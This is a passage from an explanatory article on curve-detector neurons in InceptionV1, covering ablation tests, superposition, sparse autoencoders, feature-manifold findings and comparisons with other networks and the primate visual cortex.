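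Combing, the weak preference for perpendicular lines, is also unexplained, but the hand-made network could help identify its cause. If the hand-made curve neurons also preferred such lines, even though nobody set their weights to do so, combing would more likely be a side effect of building curves out of edges than something learned from spokes and clock faces. Whatever the cause, combing would be a serious problem for purity only if the short lines could make a neuron fire strongly without a curve.

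### Does the network need curve neurons?

Leavitt and Morcos argue that research on single neurons has a general weakness. Finding a neuron that responds to some feature proves that such a neuron exists, but rarely shows whether it matters.

Morcos had already found that switching off neurons selective for one category did no more damage than switching off others. But that kind of experiment has a limitation. The rest of the network learned its weights while the neuron was present, so removing it afterwards cannot show whether the network needed to learn such a neuron in the first place. In earlier work, Leavitt and Morcos therefore changed the training itself by adding a penalty to the quantity that training minimizes:

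total loss = classification loss + α × average class selectivity

Class selectivity measures how much a neuron's response varies between categories, and a larger α penalises it more heavily. The networks still worked with little selectivity, and some became more accurate when they had less. In a follow-up study, lower selectivity also made networks more robust to common image corruptions. But Leavitt and Morcos also cite work on language models in which removing neurons selective for linguistic features did more harm than removing less selective ones.

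The results on class selectivity do not carry over to curve neurons, because a neuron can be selective for a shape without being selective for a category. Suppose a neuron's average response is 10 for clocks, 9 for cups and 9 for car wheels, and in each case a curve makes it fire. It is an excellent curve detector but has almost no class selectivity, so the penalty would hardly affect it. A network trained to avoid neurons that respond to single categories might even rely more on shapes that many categories share.

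There is some evidence that InceptionV1 uses its curve neurons. Olah and colleagues report that later neurons for circles, spirals and curved three-dimensional surfaces take input from them in the expected way. A circle detector, for example, can combine curve neurons that face different ways at different points around a ring. This makes it unlikely that the curve neurons are an accident that later layers don't use. But a large weight between two neurons shows only that the later one receives the signal. The network might classify photographs just as well without that signal, perhaps because other neurons carry similar information.

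The obvious way to test whether the curve neurons matter is to remove them, and Leavitt and Morcos use curves as their example of how to do this properly. If single neurons matter, they say, removing the ones selective for curves should lower accuracy on round objects, and the drop should be larger for more selective neurons. They also propose removing the activity along a combination of neurons that represents curves. If this lowers accuracy more, the network relies more on the combination than on individual neurons. Gorton later used sparse autoencoders to look for such combinations in InceptionV1.

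Leavitt and Morcos did not run this experiment, and Cammarata and colleagues did not measure how removing the neurons affects classification. The Circuits team did try something similar with a later InceptionV1 neuron that detects heads and necks facing right. Without it, the network misclassified animals facing right. Losing a single curve neuron would probably matter less, because its neighbours respond to similar orientations and the same branch holds about 20 other curve-related features. A fair test would have to remove all ten curve detectors at once and compare the damage with that from removing ten other neurons from the same branch. The effect on overall accuracy might still be modest, because Brendel and Bethge's network did well with patches too small to show much of a curve, so the test should focus on round objects.

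## The revised view: a real feature that single neurons only partly capture

The ten curve neurons of mixed3b do not cover the circle of orientations evenly. Cammarata and colleagues plotted the neurons' responses around a circle and found two large gaps at the top and smaller ones at the bottom. Part of their explanation was that InceptionV1 has other neurons, which they called double curve detectors, that help fill the gaps. Each double curve detector responds to curves at two orientations.

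The evidence doesn't fit well with the idea that every curve has its own neuron. *Naturally Occurring Equivariance in Neural Networks* (Olah, Cammarata et al., 2020) describes the curve neurons as ten rotated copies of one detector. Evenly spaced copies would be 36 degrees apart, and turning a photograph by 36 degrees would move each neuron's activation to its neighbour. Olah and colleagues say that this holds only approximately, and that some families of rotated neurons have "holes" where a copy is missing. Either InceptionV1 responds poorly to curves at the missing orientations, or it represents them in a way that searching through single neurons does not reveal.

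### Features spread over several neurons

Superposition would make the second explanation possible. In the example from *Zoom In*, a neuron in layer 4c detects cars by responding to windows above wheels. Olah and colleagues found that the next layer spreads the car signal over several neurons that mainly detect dogs, instead of keeping a neuron just for cars. As long as cars and dogs do not appear together, later layers can tell which is present from the pattern across these neurons.

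A layer's activations at one position, one number per neuron, define a point in a space with one axis per neuron. A feature is a direction in that space. A space of n dimensions can hold only n directions at right angles to one another, but exponentially many that are nearly at right angles. A layer can therefore represent more features than it has neurons, provided that few of them are present at once.

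A double curve detector may be an example. Two curve features could share a neuron with little confusion if the neuron's small window rarely contained both curves.

A sparse autoencoder tries to recover the original directions from recorded activations. It approximates each list of activations, x, as a sum:

x ≈ b + f₁(x)·d₁ + f₂(x)·d₂ + … + f_N(x)·d_N

Each d is a direction that the autoencoder has learned, b is a constant, and each f(x) is a number, never negative, that measures how strongly a feature is present. N is usually several times the number of neurons. Training adjusts the autoencoder to minimize

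loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + f_N)

where x̂ is the approximation. The first term penalises errors. The second penalises the total activation of the features, so that most of them are zero for any one image. A larger λ makes the penalty stronger.

### The missing curve detectors

In 2024 Gorton trained sparse autoencoders on the first five layers of InceptionV1. Gorton sampled activations from ten positions in each ImageNet photograph, favouring positions with strong activations because most of a photograph is background that barely activates the network. Training covered 5 billion activations. The autoencoder for mixed3b took its inputs only from the 5×5 branch, where earlier work had located the curve neurons, and had eight times as many features as inputs.

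Gorton then tested the features on drawn curves, as Cammarata and colleagues had tested neurons. Some features closely matched the known curve neurons. Others responded most strongly to curves in the gaps, where no single neuron's response had peaked. InceptionV1 therefore represents at least some of the missing curves, but spreads the information over several neurons.

The autoencoder also split up neuron 359 of mixed3b, one of the double curve detectors. Of the three features that contributed most to it, two each responded to one of its curves, and the third still responded to both. Gorton suspected that the third feature was a failure of the autoencoder and trained two more autoencoders with a larger penalty λ. As λ rose, the highest activation of the double feature fell, while those of the two single features grew.

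This trend supports superposition, though indirectly. If the two curves usually appeared together, one double feature would incur a smaller penalty than two single ones, and raising the penalty should not have weakened it. The trend therefore suggests that the curves mostly occur apart, but it does not show that later layers of InceptionV1 treat them as separate.

Gorton calls the work "a very early report" and supports its claims with examples rather than a systematic count. The inputs are also a problem, because Gorton had assumed that each feature would stay within one branch. Gorton later trained an autoencoder on all of mixed3b and found many features spread across branches. Even the feature most concentrated in the 5×5 branch had only about 80% of its positive weight there. For this reason, Bozoukov (2025), in *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders*,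 trained on whole layers when studying later parts of the network.

The problem is smaller for curves than for most features because curve detectors were among the most branch-specific. Gorton's curve features are probably sound, but an autoencoder restricted to one branch may have missed others.

### One loop in place of many detectors

The number of curve features is harder to determine because orientation is continuous. A larger autoencoder might find 20 where a smaller one found 12, and neither number would mean much.

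*Structuring Sparsity*, published in June 2026 by researchers at the AI company Goodfire and elsewhere, argues that there is only one curve feature. Cammarata, who led the original study, is among its authors. As a drawn curve rotates through 360 degrees, the network's activations change smoothly and trace a closed loop, a simple example of a feature manifold. On this view, the ten neurons and Gorton's features each respond to a section of the same loop.

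Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, had already shown why an autoencoder might split a loop into arcs. They trained small autoencoders on points from a circle and found that adding features kept reducing the loss slightly, up to dozens of features. With more features, each one covered a shorter arc, which they call tiling.

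Suppose the circle has radius 1 and the autoencoder has four directions at right angles. To reproduce a point halfway between two of them, it needs 0.71 of each, a total activation of 1.41. With eight evenly spaced directions, a point halfway between neighbors needs a total of only 1.08, and with 24 it needs 1.01. Adding directions therefore lowers the penalty even though the data contain nothing new.

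However, tiling did not occur when the points also varied in their distance from the centre. This may be because a feature that fires above a fixed threshold covers a wider arc on a larger circle, so narrow tiles no longer fit. Curves in photographs range from faint to bold, and their activations probably vary similarly. Michaud and colleagues do not establish whether autoencoders tile in real networks, so their result alone does not show whether Gorton's features are tiles.

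*Structuring Sparsity* approaches the question with a different kind of autoencoder, which groups its directions into blocks:

x ≈ z₁D₁ + z₂D₂ + … + z_G·D_G

Each D is now a set of several directions, and each z is a list of coordinates, one per direction. Under block sparsity, only a few blocks may be active at once, but all the coordinates in an active block can take any value, including negative ones. The length of z measures how strongly a feature is present, and the direction of z gives the feature's current state, which for a curve would be its orientation.

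Blocks can also make a description shorter. Picking one of 1,000 blocks takes about 10 bits of information. If each block holds four directions, picking four of the 4,000 directions separately takes about 43 bits. *Structuring Sparsity* found that blocks gave shorter descriptions than single directions on DINOv3, a vision model from 2025, and that blocks of around two to four dimensions worked best. It does not report this comparison for InceptionV1's curves.

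The method also worked on artificial data made by adding known shapes such as circles and spheres. Individual blocks recovered 93% to 97% of the variance in each shape, while an ordinary sparse autoencoder recovered about 53%. But this data followed the assumptions behind block sparsity, so the test shows that the method can find manifolds where they exist but gives little evidence of how often networks contain them.

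For InceptionV1, the researchers used blocks of 16 dimensions, far more than a circle needs. One block stayed active for drawn curves at every orientation and reproduced the whole loop. To describe the loop's shape, they split the block's output m(θ) at orientation θ into Fourier modes, or harmonics:

m(θ) = m₀ + Σ (a_ω cos ωθ + b_ω sin ωθ), for ω = 1, 2, 3, …

Here m₀, a_ω and b_ω are fixed lists of numbers. The ω = 1 mode completes one cycle as the curve makes a full turn, so it distinguishes every orientation. It accounts for 59% of the variance. The ω = 2 mode completes two cycles, so it cannot distinguish a curve from the same curve turned by 180 degrees. It accounts for 18%. The ω = 3 mode repeats every 120 degrees and accounts for 12%.

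### How a neuron can respond to part of a loop

An invented example shows how one loop could produce both ordinary and double curve neurons. In the simplest case, the loop is a circle, and a curve at orientation θ lies at the point (cos θ, sin θ). Suppose a neuron computes cos(θ − θ₀) and fires when the result exceeds 0.9. It responds only to curves within about 26 degrees of θ₀, so it looks like a detector for that orientation. If its neighbour's θ₀ is 70 degrees away, neither fires in the 18 degrees between their ranges. The layer can still represent those curves if other neurons respond there.

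If a neuron computes cos 2θ, its output is 1 at both 0 and 180 degrees. With the same threshold, it fires within about 13 degrees of either, so it looks like a detector for two opposite curves. A neuron could also compute a mixture such as cos θ + 2 cos 2θ, which equals 3 at 0 degrees and 1 at 180 degrees. This resembles the curve neurons in the layers before mixed3b, many of which respond weakly to curves facing the opposite way.

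The higher modes might only reflect noise, because enough Fourier modes can add up to any loop, including one distorted by noise. An appendix to *Structuring Sparsity* tests this by keeping only the first mode of the network's response and replacing everything else with random noise of the same total strength. Each higher mode then accounted for only 0.04% of the same block's variance. The real second and third modes were over 300 times larger, so noise does not explain them.

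But this test is easy to pass. The noise was spread over about 900 modes, leaving very little in each, whereas almost any smooth loop that is not a perfect circle would put a noticeable share into the second and third. So the test does not rule out that the modes simply reflect the curve neurons' known tuning curves. The neurons are axes of the space that contains the loop, and any group of neurons with overlapping, bell-shaped tuning curves will trace a loop.

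The width of the bell-shaped tuning curves determines how the variance is divided among the modes. If each curve is a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, in radians, the variance in mode ω is proportional to exp(−ω²σ²). The last row of the table gives the result for σ = 20 degrees, chosen for illustration.

| Share of variance | ω = 1 | ω = 2 | ω = 3 | ω = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw response of InceptionV1 | 43.6% | 25.9% | 16.8% | 7.4% |
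| Output of the curve block | 58.9% | 18.3% | 12.0% | 7.2% |
| First mode plus noise, after the block | 65.6% | 0.04% | 0.04% | 0.04% |
| Bell-shaped tuning curves (calculated) | 43% | 30% | 16% | 7% |

The calculated shares are close to those of the network's raw response. The higher modes are real, but they are roughly what neurons like those described in *Curve Detectors* would produce. The loop is therefore consistent with the 2020 measurements and describes them more simply, with one variable in place of a list of detectors whose length depends on the method used to find them.

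Whether InceptionV1 itself uses the loop as a unit is a separate question. Researchers could test this by moving the activations along the loop and checking whether later layers respond as if the curve had turned. *Structuring Sparsity* reports this kind of intervention on an image generator, but not on InceptionV1.

### Two explanations of double responses

*Structuring Sparsity* uses the second mode to explain why some families of curve neurons repeat after 180 degrees, and credits that observation to *Naturally Occurring Equivariance*. But Olah and colleagues wrote only that "some rotationally equivariant features" repeat this way because of symmetry, without singling out curve detectors. Lines are an obvious case, since a line turned by 180 degrees is the same line. The weak opposite responses of the earlier curve neurons fit the explanation better.

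Gorton instead explains double curve neurons as two separate features sharing a neuron. In that case, the neuron's two preferred orientations can be any distance apart and one response can be stronger than the other, whereas a neuron that carried only the second mode would respond equally at two orientations exactly 180 degrees apart. Gorton says only that double curve neurons respond to "two very different orientations", and *Structuring Sparsity* does not discuss neuron 359, so the two explanations may apply to different neurons.

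Measuring the angle between the peaks in neuron 359's tuning curve would test whether the curve is a pure second mode, since an angle far from 180 degrees would rule that out. A mixture of modes could still fit, but that would explain little because some mixture fits every possible tuning curve.

### Curves in other networks and in the brain

If curve detection is a natural step in vision, other networks should learn it too. Olah and colleagues informally observed curve detectors in AlexNet, VGG19 and ResNetV2-50. They also saw a few low-level features recur in networks trained on photographs of places. But two neurons can be strongly correlated without detecting the same thing. Finding the same features in several networks, connected by the same pattern of weights, would be better evidence.

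A third article on curve neurons was meant to follow *Curve Circuits* and compare models, but it is not in the Circuits thread.

A smaller experiment in *Naturally Occurring Equivariance* provides some support. Olah and colleagues trained a network loosely based on InceptionV1 and forced half of its neurons to come in 16 rotated copies. The network developed curve detectors in the layer corresponding to mixed3b, even though it was not tuned and classified photographs very badly. The design guaranteed rotated copies of some feature, but not that the feature would be a curve.

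Stronger evidence comes from a vision transformer, a type of model that processes an image as a grid of patches. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* used sparse autoencoders to find curve features in the model's second layer. Each responded to curves at a particular angle, and together they covered all 360 degrees. The paper also traced how the model builds a feature for the upper half of a curve. Colour-contrast features feed into a line detector, which feeds into a simpler curve detector, and the outputs of the line and curve detectors combine to form the final feature. InceptionV1 builds its curve neurons in much the same way.

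The authors and outside raters both found autoencoder features easier to interpret than raw neurons in every layer of this transformer, so a search limited to single neurons might have missed the curves. But the separate angles may partly be a product of the autoencoder, for the same reason as in InceptionV1.

The curve detectors also have parallels in the brain. In 2001 and 2002, Pasupathy and Connor reported cells in area V4 of the monkey visual cortex that respond to the curvature of a boundary together with its position on the object. "Artiphysiology," a study that preceded "Curve Detectors," found units in AlexNet that fit a model of such cells. Cammarata and colleagues also note that when researchers optimized images for a neuron in macaque V4, one of the images it responded to most strongly was a circle with lines pointing outwards, much like the combing in InceptionV1.

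The curve neurons of mixed3b are a partial match for V4, because they mainly distinguish orientation and respond to a wide range of curvatures. *Structuring Sparsity* instead compares the curve block with the earlier visual areas V1 and V2. It predicts that deeper layers should contain a more V4-like code that combines curvature with position on the object, but does not test this.
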